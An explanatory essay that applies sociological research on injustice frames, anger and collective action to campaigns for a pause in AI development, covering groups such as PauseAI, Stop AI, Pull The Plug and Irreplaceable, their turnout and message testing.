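# Injustice framing, villains and concrete targets in AI pause campaigns

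## What is an injustice frame, and who is campaigning for an AI pause?

An injustice frame is an account that presents a harm as a moral wrong, holds identifiable people or institutions responsible for it, and so invites anger. The term is used in the sociology of protest, where a "frame" is any account of a situation from which people learn what is wrong, why it matters and what to do. Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how movements build these accounts and which ones get people to protest.

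Campaigns for a pause in AI development are a hard case for this theory. Since 2023, groups in Europe and the United States have demanded a pause, or a halt to developing more capable general AI systems until stated conditions are met. Some call it a freeze. The worst harm they warn of, human extinction, has no victims yet. The usual explanation for the danger is a race among companies and countries, each of which can blame the others. To draw a crowd, an organiser has to identify a wrong, someone who is committing it, and something the crowd could win.

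### How framing works

Grievances are common but protest is rare, so grievances alone cannot explain why people protest. Sociologists long looked for the explanation in a movement's resources, such as money and members, and its political opportunities, such as a divided government. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), Robert Benford and David Snow reviewed research on another factor, how organisers interpret a situation. They divided this work, called framing, into three tasks they had first set out in 1988. Diagnostic framing names a problem and its cause. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to get it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves instead of leaving it to others.

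For example, if the heating fails in a city homeless shelter, the residents' organiser might offer the diagnosis that the contractor who runs the building has stopped paying for repairs. The remedy would be a clause in the city's contract that ties payment to monthly inspections. The reason to act would be that the council votes on the contract next Tuesday and has never seen forty shelter residents in its public gallery.

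The organiser could instead have blamed the same cold night on homelessness and said the government should solve it. That may well be true, but it gives the residents very little to do. Daniel Cress and David Snow drew nearly the same contrast in a 2000 study of fifteen organisations working on behalf of homeless Americans. They counted a frame as inarticulate if it blamed "the government" for "homelessness", and as articulate if it took up shelter conditions and called on the service providers to correct them. Of the factors they examined, clear diagnoses and remedies mattered most to whether an organisation got what it wanted. But fifteen cases is a small sample, and the groups with clear frames may have succeeded because they were well run.

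William Gamson gave a different account in *Talking Politics* (1992). He argued that people must believe and feel three things before they act together: injustice, agency and identity. Injustice is moral indignation, which Gamson called "hot cognition", a term from psychology for a judgment that comes with emotion attached, unlike a dispassionate finding that some arrangement is inequitable. Agency is the belief that people can change their situation by acting together, which later researchers mostly call efficacy. Identity is a sense of who "we" are, usually against a "they" with other interests or values.

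In the shelter, injustice is the residents' anger that the contractor took the city's money and let them freeze. Agency is their belief that they can sway the council by filling its gallery. Identity is the forty residents' sense that they are one group, opposed to the contractor's managers, rather than strangers who each had a bad night.

The two schemes overlap considerably. Motivational framing contributes to agency, and a diagnosis that names a wrongdoer supplies injustice. They differ when a diagnosis identifies a cause but no wrongdoer. For example, "the boiler was forty years old" explains why a dormitory is cold but doesn't make anyone angry. Benford and Snow doubted that every movement needs an injustice frame, since many religious and self-help movements seem to manage without one. They thought such frames were common among movements that want political or economic change, which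 include pause campaigns.

### Why abstract causes produce resignation

In Gamson's account, indignation depends on how concrete the cause of the harm is. People who lose a house in an earthquake grieve, but they have nobody to be indignant with, because nobody chose it. He thought that people respond to "the system" or to market forces in much the same way. If a factory closes because of globalisation, it seems sensible to accept the closure and make the best of what remains. If it closes because its directors moved the work abroad to raise their own bonuses, the workers have suffered a wrong as well as a loss, because the directors could have decided differently.

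Gamson developed the argument alongside a study of how groups of working people talk about politics, and returned to it in "Constructing Social Protest", his chapter in Johnston and Klandermans's *Social Movements* (1995). He also saw the opposite danger. Hardship often does have large impersonal causes, and an organiser looking for someone to blame can pick a trivial target, so that people direct their anger at one bad manager and leave in place the arrangement that produced him. In his view, a good frame explains the broad forces and identifies the people who work them.

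People describe AI as a natural force, like weather, more than they do most subjects. In Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, from October 2026, Ginnia Cheng sums up the message that the public has been hearing as "AI is coming, whether you like it or not." People are told to adapt or fall behind. On Gamson's theory, an audience that accepts this description will not protest, however frightened it is, because fear of something inevitable gives people no reason to act.

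### Culprit and target

The culprit, who bears the blame for the wrong, need not be the target, the person or body a campaign presses because they can grant its demand. In the shelter case, the contractor is the culprit, but the council is the target because only it can rewrite the contract, even if the worst it did was fail to check. Organisers sometimes press a secondary target, who cannot grant the demand but has power over someone who can, such as the party leader whose backing the councillors need at the next election.

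A campaign can go wrong by confusing these. Forty people who shout outside the contractor's office may feel better without having reached anyone who votes on the contract. An organiser who thinks only about the target may struggle to draw residents, who are unlikely to give up an evening for a dry proposal for monthly inspections unless they are angry with someone.

### The campaigns

The demand for a pause reached a wide audience through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the laboratories continued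 training.

Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. It wants a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) said its reach extended to more than 14 countries. Its British arm, PauseAI UK, led by Joseph Miller, has organised some of the largest marches, and their routes suggest whom the organisers are targeting. Marchers went past AI companies' London offices in February 2026 and to Downing Street in November. Boero reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (2026) that the French branch, Pause IA, had announced a march through Paris on 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty.

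PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, came from environmental policy. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, he described the group as a big tent for anyone who accepts its proposed solutions. He said it absolutely must avoid the partisan polarisation that happened with climate change in the United States.

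Activists formed Stop AI in Oakland, California, in 2024. It goes further than PauseAI by seeking a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, whereas PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity. Stop the AI Race is also active around San Francisco. One of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke at a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

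ControlAI focuses more on influencing politicians and public opinion than on street protest. It ran a campaign in London before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an advocacy group with a few billboards of its own in the city, acknowledged that ControlAI's campaign was bigger. ControlAI also published a poll with YouGov on public support for strict limits on AI.

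The two newest groups come from outside the AI safety world. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull The Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the group calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who would decide how AI should develop. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* asks the British government for regulation and democratic oversight and emphasizes harms AI products already cause, so the group's campaign is not strictly for a pause.

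Irreplaceable launched in the United States in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The group wants federal legislation, and its stated goal, to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", is close to Gamson's idea of an injustice frame.

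These people march together but have little in common. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer whom Huck profiled, put her astrophysics studies on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Royle reported in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) that 35 people came to Pull The Plug's demonstration of 5 December 2026 by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre near Great Torrington. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organisation, told the February crowd: "We do not agree on everything." He said they shared the conclusion that they should slow down. In Gamson's terms, the coalition has a common demand but is still working out who its "we" is.

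### How many people turn up

In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Miller recalls that he and fellow campaigner Alistair Stewart were the only people at PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Holly Elmore, speaking as executive director of PauseAI US, once explained such low turnout by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

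Later counts need some care. PauseAI claimed more than 300 people at the London march of 28 February 2026, and Transformer estimated 300 at the peak. Pull The Plug's figure of 500 covers everyone who came during the day, including those at the assembly afterwards. On 20 October, Irreplaceable organised walkouts across 50 American cities and college campuses. That is an impressive spread for a group two months old, but KQED counted only one of the crowds, about two dozen people outside OpenAI.

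Estimates of the turnout at PauseAI UK's march on 21 November differ more. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported close to 1,000 marchers, most of them young, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026). Neither explains how it got its number, so "about 1,000" is best taken as the upper end. The estimate of hundreds for the 5 December march comes from Socialist Worker, which supported the march and had no motive to understate its size.

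| Date | Protest | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug, past AI companies' London offices | About 300 at peak, up to 500 over the day | Transformer |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkouts, 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | KQED |
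| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, from the BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds, or close to 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; CiudadCCS |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull The Plug's March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Royle |

The movement grew in the autumn of 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September, and its November march was probably the largest it had held. Campaigners had hoped for this kind of growth. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the protests double every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations for a global pause. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate gives a little over 700 by late November, and the real march was at least that large. But growing from a thousand people to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly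 six years at the same rate, and Rehman thinks there may be two years left.

The movement is also still very small compared with the public concern reported in polls. In a 2023 survey by ControlAI and YouGov, 60% of Britons backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A campaign group was involved in that poll, and it is three years old, but surveys from other sources lean the same way on milder questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of the public would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% in 2023. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* cites a representative poll in which around nine in ten people wanted fairness, safety and social benefit to come before economic gain or speed. People can support regulation without supporting a pause, but if the 60% figure is roughly right, some thirty million British adults agree with a demand at least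 as strong as PauseAI's. About one in thirty thousand of them walked to Downing Street in November.

Most supporters of any cause take no action. Benford and Snow, following the Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans, distinguish consensus mobilisation (winning people's agreement) from action mobilisation (getting those who agree to do something). Much of the agreement the pause campaigns needed already existed when they started, but they have only begun to mobilise people to act.

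## Do anger and blame make people join a movement?

Most people who agree with a protest stay at home. Gamson's theory suggests one reason is that they are worried but not angry with anyone. Psychologists have tested much of this theory by asking people, over several decades, how unfairly others treat their group, how angry this makes them, and whether they would sign a petition or join a march. The answers are moderately correlated. There is much less evidence that people also need a villain to be angry with.

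### How well anger predicts protest

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, pooled research on all three of Gamson's components. They found 65 samples of people that measured a sense of injustice, 53 that measured efficacy and 64 that measured identity. They then calculated how strongly each component correlated with collective action, defined as supporting a protest, being willing to take part or actually taking part. The average correlations were .35 for injustice, .34 for efficacy and .38 for identity, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

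Psychologists call correlations of this size medium. Suppose we split 200 people into the 100 who feel more wronged and the 100 who feel less wronged. If feeling wronged were unrelated to willingness to protest, 50 of the more wronged group would be among the 100 people most willing to protest. At a correlation of .35, about 61 would be (assuming that both attitudes follow a bell curve). That is a real advantage for an organiser, but the other 39 would still be in the less willing half.

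Anger about unfair treatment was more closely linked to collective action than the belief that the treatment was unfair. The average correlation was .49 in studies that asked whether people were angry or resentful, and .34 in studies that asked only whether they considered their treatment unfair. This fits Gamson's idea of hot cognition, since people who consider a rule unfair may be more likely to protest if they are also angry about it.

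The results also varied widely, from −.28, where people with a stronger sense of injustice were less inclined to protest, to .73. The kind of grievance explains some of this variation. Injustice predicted protest better when the wrong was new and specific, such as a rise in tuition fees or a plant being built nearby (.41), than when it was a long-standing disadvantage, such as discrimination against women (.28). Van Zomeren and colleagues suggest that people may come to see old disadvantages as natural, and that they have fewer ways to change them. By the same reasoning, a planned data centre near Great Torrington should be easier to get angry about than the general direction of the AI industry.

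Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong. All four motivations had medium-sized correlations with collective action, and each helped predict it after controlling for the others. The strongest forms were emotional injustice, moral conviction and identification with a political cause. The four motivations also applied to people from advantaged groups who protest on behalf of others, so a campaign can recruit people who aren't victims.

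Anger doesn't seem to make people much more confident that protest can work, though. In the 27 samples from the 2008 analysis that measured injustice, efficacy and identity together, the correlation between injustice and efficacy was only .12. An organiser who has made a crowd furious with a company still has to persuade it that a march could change what the company does. That persuasion matters as much as the anger, because injustice and efficacy predicted protest equally well in those samples.

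### What people say and what they do

Most of these studies asked people what they would do. When researchers looked at what people had done, the correlations were usually smaller. The 2021 figures below come from the online supplement to Agostini and van Zomeren's article, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*.

| Motivation | Intention, 2008 | Behaviour, 2008 | Intention, 2021 | Behaviour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
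| Injustice | .36 | .21 | .39 | .25 |
| Efficacy | .36 | .25 | .40 | .24 |
| Identity | .37 | .30 | .43 | .30 |
| Moral conviction | – | – | .36 | .36 |

The .21 for injustice comes from ten samples. In the imaginary group of 200, about 57 of the 100 who felt more wronged would be among the 100 most likely to act, only seven more than expected by chance. "Behaviour" here also includes signing a petition and people's own reports of past actions, so even these figures don't measure only observed turnout at protests. Moral conviction predicted behaviour as strongly as it predicted intentions, but again only ten samples measured behaviour.

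In a 1999 study of Dutch farmers, De Weerd and Klandermans found that stated intentions to join demonstrations and blockades predicted well who had taken part two years later. It's less clear how far this would hold for people who have never organised together and have just told a pollster that they are worried about AI.

Anger may lead people to protest, but protesting may also make them angrier. Gamson pointed out that some people act first, often because friends bring them along, and develop the political beliefs afterwards. Van Zomeren and colleagues tried to determine the direction by looking separately at studies that could show cause and effect, mostly because the researchers had manipulated the sense of injustice. The average correlation in those studies was .37, almost the same as the .36 in the rest. They argued that if protesting made people much angrier, surveys should have shown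 a stronger link than the experiments did.

That is reassuring but indirect. In the 2021 analysis, only 9 of the 259 injustice samples allowed a causal reading. The average link in those 9 was .29, with a margin of error of .15 to .41, so it may be much weaker than the .37 in the other samples or no weaker at all. Unpublished samples showed a stronger link than published ones (.45 against .36), so the usual worry that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished looks less serious. Anger probably causes some willingness to protest, but the exact size of the effect is too uncertain to build a campaign on.

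None of these averages isolates the effect of blame, because the studies count unfair procedures, undeserved hardship and mistreatment by another group as "injustice" whether or not there is an obvious culprit. The research therefore supports Gamson's claim that anger leads to protest much better than it supports his claim that only a concrete culprit can produce the anger.

### What stories do to blame

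Experiments on television news bear more directly on blame. Gamson's chapter in Johnston and Klandermans describes a series in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people different versions of reports on the same political issues. Some versions focused on a particular case or event, and others on general conditions and statistics. Viewers who saw the particular cases were less likely to hold public officials responsible for the problem or for fixing it.

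A movement may need to do more than put a human face on its cause. A film about one laid-off steelworker may make viewers cry but leave them thinking about his bad luck, or about why he didn't retrain. If the organiser wants them to blame the directors who closed the mill, or the ministers who allowed it, the film has to include those people too.

Another set of experiments, by Iyengar and Donald Kinder, suggests that viewers need a "we" as well as a "they". Iyengar and Kinder edited news broadcasts to vary how much coverage of civil rights, unemployment and Social Security people saw, then asked them which national problems mattered most. Extra coverage of civil rights had a particularly large effect on Black viewers, and extra coverage of Social Security on elderly ones. But extra coverage of unemployment affected people without jobs no more than people with them. Iyengar and Kinder suspected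 that people experience discrimination as something that happens to their group, but losing a job as something that happens to them alone.

Stories can change minds. *Narrative and Social Movements* (Polletta and Chen, 2011) reviews experiments in which readers who became absorbed in a story moved towards the beliefs it implied. When asked to circle anything that seemed false, the most absorbed readers circled the least. The change in attitude tended to last, and sometimes grew. But stories had no effect when their message was too explicit, which is a risk for a campaign that portrays its villain crudely. The experiments also measured opinions rather than participation, and the campaigns' main difficulty is getting people who already agree to turn up.

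Polletta and Chen describe framing theory's claims that good frames are clear and consistent as "more asserted than empirically tested", and say that nobody knows whether a frame needs a clearly defined opponent to be effective. Benford (1997), one of the theory's founders, had already complained that researchers in the field were neglecting systematic empirical studies.

Gamson accepted that the right photograph or slogan could set off a burst of indignation. But he objected that organisers who look for such "hot buttons" treat people as customers to manipulate, and that people who feel manipulated are unlikely to come away believing in their own power. If he is right, a campaign can raise anger in a way that lowers efficacy, and the meta-analyses give no reason to expect that doing so would increase participation.

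### The case of nuclear power

*Talking Politics* is surprisingly relevant to AI for a book published in 1992. Gamson studied about forty groups of people in the Boston area, none of them college-educated, as they discussed affirmative action, nuclear power, the troubles of American industry and the Arab-Israeli conflict. He compared the conversations with press and television coverage of the same issues, and looked for injustice, agency and identity in both.

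Gamson chose issues that differed from one another. Nuclear power was the one on which experts most often claimed knowledge that ordinary people lacked, and it didn't seem to set any large social group against another. Both are true of advanced AI. Gamson later cautioned that whether an issue is technical or remote depends largely on how people frame it. A vivid imagination or a convincing argument can make a remote issue feel close to people's own lives.

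Injustice was central to the media's treatment of affirmative action. It also appeared in coverage of the steel industry, but the blame fell on Japanese competitors and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, whom critics faulted for expensive safety rules, rather than on the American steel companies that had stopped investing in their own mills. Injustice was barely visible in coverage of nuclear power and the Arab-Israeli conflict. These results describe the news, not what people said in the groups. But Gamson also found that ideas that circulate within a movement and never reach the mass media rarely come up in ordinary people's conversations. Most Americans of the time had probably never heard anyone describe nuclear power as a wrong that someone was doing to them.

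The movement against nuclear power still grew. In 1977 the Clamshell Alliance occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and the police arrested the demonstrators. According to Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, the governor gave in after two weeks of negotiations and released them on favourable terms. Within a year, three dozen similar groups had formed around the country, with names such as Abalone, Catfish and Conchshell. They saw direct action as the alternative to years of legal challenges, which in their view had failed to stop a single plant.

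Gamson's account of the television coverage helps explain this. The networks covered Seabrook as a contest between the governor and the Alliance and said very little about nuclear power itself. Viewers learned hardly anything about why the reactor might be wrong, but they did see that a crowd with backpacks, guitars and Frisbees could cause a governor serious trouble. Gamson thought the media had on balance helped the anti-nuclear movement, because this coverage gave the next town with a planned reactor an example to follow. Seabrook therefore seems to have spread efficacy, the belief that protest can work, more than anger.

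*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) offers a rival explanation. It traces the movement to the early 1970s, when changes in financial and energy markets threatened the nuclear industry and its political allies rushed to defend it. Their defense exposed how closely industry and government worked together, and gave opponents a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. The two accounts may describe different people. Perhaps the founders were angry and many of those who followed them were mainly impressed. The story activists preferred to tell set the public against the nuclear industry and its friends in government, but it reached the news only in a weak form.

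### Movements that failed, and movements without a villain

Seabrook is a famous success, like most of the cases from which people draw lessons about protest. Gamson wrote that movements that mobilise people "always" offer a frame that calls for collective action, but he also noted that many movements fail to rouse people who ought to be outraged. An organiser can learn very little from the first claim unless somebody checks whether the failed movements offered the same kind of frame.

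Looking only at movements that grew can't show whether having a villain helps. Suppose ten movements grew and nine of them had a villain, while a hundred others died young and ninety of those had a villain too. Then 9 of the 99 movements with a villain grew, as did 1 of the 11 without one. Both rates are one in eleven, so the villain made no difference. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, found that researchers had done little systematic work on what movements achieve, so for most of the field's history nobody could have made this comparison with real numbers.

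The movement against drunk driving had a concrete wrongdoer to blame, the drunk driver who kills a child, though it is often cited as a movement without an enemy. Sociologists call it a consensus movement because it had wide support and little or no organised opposition. Hardly anyone will campaign for drunk driving, whereas an AI pause has opponents with a great deal of money, so its campaigners can't count on meeting so little resistance.

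Gamson was sceptical of campaigns whose "we" includes everybody. He argued that when humankind is the victim and pollution or war is the enemy, people hear a call to improve their own behaviour, because they have no group to join and no one outside it to confront. A campaign against human extinction can easily define "we" this way. It can avoid this by naming people whose decisions must change, but then it can no longer treat everyone as being on its side.

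People in Youngstown, Ohio, had a company to blame for the closure of a local steel mill, but their campaign to save it failed. In 1969 the Lykes Corporation, a conglomerate based in New Orleans, acquired the local steel company and used that company's cash to pay off debts and buy other businesses instead of modernising the plant. In September 1977 Lykes announced that it would close its largest mill in the area and lay off 4,100 people. By one estimate, suppliers and shops would lose another 3,600 jobs. Religious leaders formed a coalition to buy the mill and run it jointly with the workers and the town, and thousands of residents pledged their savings.

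The plan collapsed when the Carter administration failed to support the loan guarantees it needed. Lykes was the obvious party to blame, but the decision lay in Washington, where the coalition had much less influence. The national press gave it little help. Gamson looked at two weeks of commentary in fifty daily newspapers, three television networks and three newsmagazines, and found no mention of what the people of Youngstown were trying to do. The town had plenty of people willing to join, and pledging their savings was a far greater commitment than walking to Downing Street. A clear culprit may well help a movement recruit, but recruiting people didn't secure the loan guarantees in Youngstown.

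Cress and Snow (2000) studied homeless organisations in eight American cities. Their study is more useful than any single case because some groups got much more of what they wanted than others. The groups with clear diagnoses and remedies did best. But the study measured what the groups won from the authorities, not how many people they recruited. A clear diagnosis also doesn't have to be angry. A group could hold a service provider responsible for the state of a shelter without thinking the provider wicked.

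## What wrong do pause campaigns say is being done?

Campaigners against AI can point to several wrongs. Companies trained their models on artists' work without asking. Workers fear for their jobs and parents for their children, and many people resent a few executives deciding how everyone else will live. PauseAI's leaders warn above all that AI could kill us. Any of these is an injustice in Gamson's sense only if someone who could have acted differently has wronged somebody. A pause campaign also needs a wrong that halting AI development would put right.

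### The wrongs people already feel

Stolen work is the clearest injustice, because the victims are real writers and musicians whom the companies could have paid. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that about 800 people, including members of R.E.M., have signed up to Stealing Isn't Innovation, a campaign against AI companies training on copyrighted material without consent or compensation. Transformer reports that a picture-book maker at the London march of February 2026 had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". But a company could settle with all of these people by buying licences and still train a larger model.

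Lost jobs affect far more people but are harder to present as a wrong. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that focus group participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, which fits Iyengar and Kinder's suspicion that people see losing a job as a private misfortune.

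Harm to children is harder to dismiss than job loss, which people can answer by telling workers to retrain. In August 2025, news outlets reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot, and Google searches about AI and suicide jumped. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation", close to zero for years, rose at the same time. Parents can point to an injured child and a company to hold responsible. But the obvious remedy is to make chatbots safe for children or keep children off them, and neither would stop anyone from developing more capable models.

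The complaint about rule by unelected companies comes closer to the case for a pause. *UK AI Compass*, a report on British attitudes, describes people as wary of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future, and says that a British logo on the same model wouldn't reassure them. They want to know who gets to decide. Under this complaint, everyone who has to live with the companies' decisions is already being wronged. A pause would take at least one big decision away from the companies, but a citizens' assembly with full power over AI might vote to continue developing it.

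### Why extinction is harder to call a wrong

A pause is the most natural remedy for the risk of extinction, but that risk is the hardest of these grievances to present as an injustice. It has no victims yet. It will never have any if AI causes no catastrophe, and none would survive an extinction to protest. People can also dispute the probability of extinction, whereas they usually need an act to condemn before they get angry. And extinction would harm everyone, including the executives and their children, which makes it look more like an accident than a wrong that some people do to others. Gamson's doubts about campaigns whose "we" is all of humankind apply fully here.

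Trippenbach and colleagues also point to psychological obstacles. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. These are plausible reasons for an extinction warning to have little effect, but the researchers acknowledge that they inferred them from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

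Campaigners can avoid much of this difficulty by saying that the wrong lies in imposing the risk, rather than in the deaths. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a ten-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at your head while you sleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and you never find out. You have lost nothing, but most people would say that he wronged you, because he exposed you to a one-in-ten risk of death without your consent. The law often takes a similar view, as when police arrest drunk drivers who haven't hit anybody.

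On this argument, everyone alive today is already being wronged, because the companies are building the systems now. The wrong doesn't fall on everyone equally. Although the executives would die with the rest of us if the gamble failed, they chose to take it and will get richer if it succeeds, while most people had no say in it.

One objection to this argument is that if everyone had to agree to every risk, nobody could drive, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them. We accept traffic because the risk from each trip is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the speed limits. Defenders of the AI companies can say that nearly everyone would benefit from AI too, if it cures diseases and makes people richer. Campaigners can reply that a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds,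 and that a one-in-ten chance of death is far greater than the risk from a passing car.

It's also unclear what consent could mean for a risk that eight billion people share. They will never agree unanimously, so someone has to decide for them, normally an elected government in a democracy. A government that knows about the danger and lets development continue has arguably consented on its citizens' behalf. Campaigners can answer that no government has asked its voters whether they accept a serious chance of extinction, and that most Britons in ControlAI's 2023 poll wanted a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The complaint about risk then becomes nearly the same as the complaint about rule by companies, because both object to a few people making a decision that belongs to everyone.

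The argument also works only if the risk is real. If the true chance of extinction is one in a billion, the man in the bedroom might as well be holding a toy gun. Campaigners therefore rely heavily on what people inside the companies believe. Someone who thinks a gun may be loaded does wrong by pulling the trigger, even if the gun turns out to be empty.

### Rewriting a warning

Two such insiders made news in September 2026. Bright (2026), in *The anti-AI uprising is here*, recounts how Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will eliminate humankind in the next decade at 10%. As a plain warning, Hubinger's estimate might read:

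"There is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years."

An organiser could turn it into an injustice claim:

"Anthropic is building a technology that one of its own researchers gives a one-in-ten chance of killing you and your children within ten years. Nobody asked whether you would accept those odds. If the gamble pays off, the company's owners will make a fortune."

Both versions use the same 10% figure, but the first describes AI doing something to humanity in the future, while the second describes a company doing something to the reader now. In the second, people inside the company believe the figure, so a reader who doesn't know whether it is correct can still ask why the company is carrying on. The last sentence distinguishes those who would profit from those who only bear the risk.

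The second version is also less fair. Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer, so it would be false to say that Anthropic's own models carry a 10% risk. The claim also leaves out Anthropic's statement that it wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt such work. An organiser who wants people to be angry with someone will be tempted to drop such details.

A court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher who had blocked OpenAI's entrance with other members of Stop AI. According to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called the trial farcical because a non-violent protester was going to jail while AI executives, who say their future products may cause human extinction, were not. The district attorney saw the verdict as a rejection of protesters who endanger public safety. Tegmark's comparison may persuade even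 people who think extinction is unlikely, because it appeals to their belief in equal treatment before the law.

Small choices of wording can undo the effect of an injustice frame. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says, "We're building systems that we don't know how to control." He adds that experts say these systems could kill everybody, and asks why we would do that. The "we" includes Sherman's audience, most of whom aren't building anything, while "they" would have given the audience someone to be angry with.

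### What the campaigns say

PauseAI's leaders give extinction the most prominence. At the February march they spoke about existential risk, while speakers from outside the group raised other concerns. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared the present to the dawn of nuclear weapons, when in her view countries could choose to cooperate instead of competing. She described a danger that everyone shares and accused nobody in particular of wrongdoing. When the march stopped outside Meta's offices, the chant was directed at an opponent but didn't mention extinction. The master of ceremonies asked the crowd whether it trusted "them" to protect its jobs, its data and its children, and the crowd shouted "no".

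Irreplaceable fits Gamson's theory much better. Its website opens by saying that "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" in a few rooms in Northern California are trying to write the future of civilisation and regard everyone else as collateral damage. It accuses them of taking jobs, making children less safe and driving up electricity bills. It treats extinction as one more harm from the same people, who it says "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and don't care as long as the money keeps coming. Executives' own warnings give some support to the claim about what they admit, but the claim that they don't care is Irreplaceable's reading of their motives.

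Pull The Plug concentrates on harm that has already happened. Its call for the London march of 5 December, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists copyright theft, misinformation, invasions of privacy and damage to the environment, and says that women, racialised people and trans people suffer more than others. It doesn't mention extinction, but Frieda Lurken, one of the group's founders, told Transformer that campaigners could talk about present harms and also about "less likely but very serious scenarios".

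| | PauseAI's leaders | Irreplaceable | Pull The Plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grievance | A threat to everyone's survival | Executives deciding everyone's future | Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI |
| Other harms | Autonomous weapons | Jobs, children, electricity bills | Copyright theft, misinformation, privacy, environment |
| Place of extinction | Central | The reason for a "slowdown", the last of three goals | Absent from its call to march |

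Irreplaceable and Pull The Plug both object to who makes the decisions about AI. PauseAI could make the same objection without changing its views, since it already wants advanced AI under democratic control.

### What the message tests found

Several organisations have tested which AI harms motivate people, and extinction has usually done badly. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about an AI harm, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, gives the results as an index on which environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

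The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores the harms relative to one another. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and reading about extinction may still have made a fair number of people willing to. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, but that figure combines people who read about different harms, so it can't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits the earlier research on protest. However, people who are more ready to act may also get angry more easily.

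Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages in the United States to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public opinion on AI, worked on the paper with the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign consultancy Blue State. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people across the country. Each respondent saw four of the eighteen messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. They did this fifteen times.

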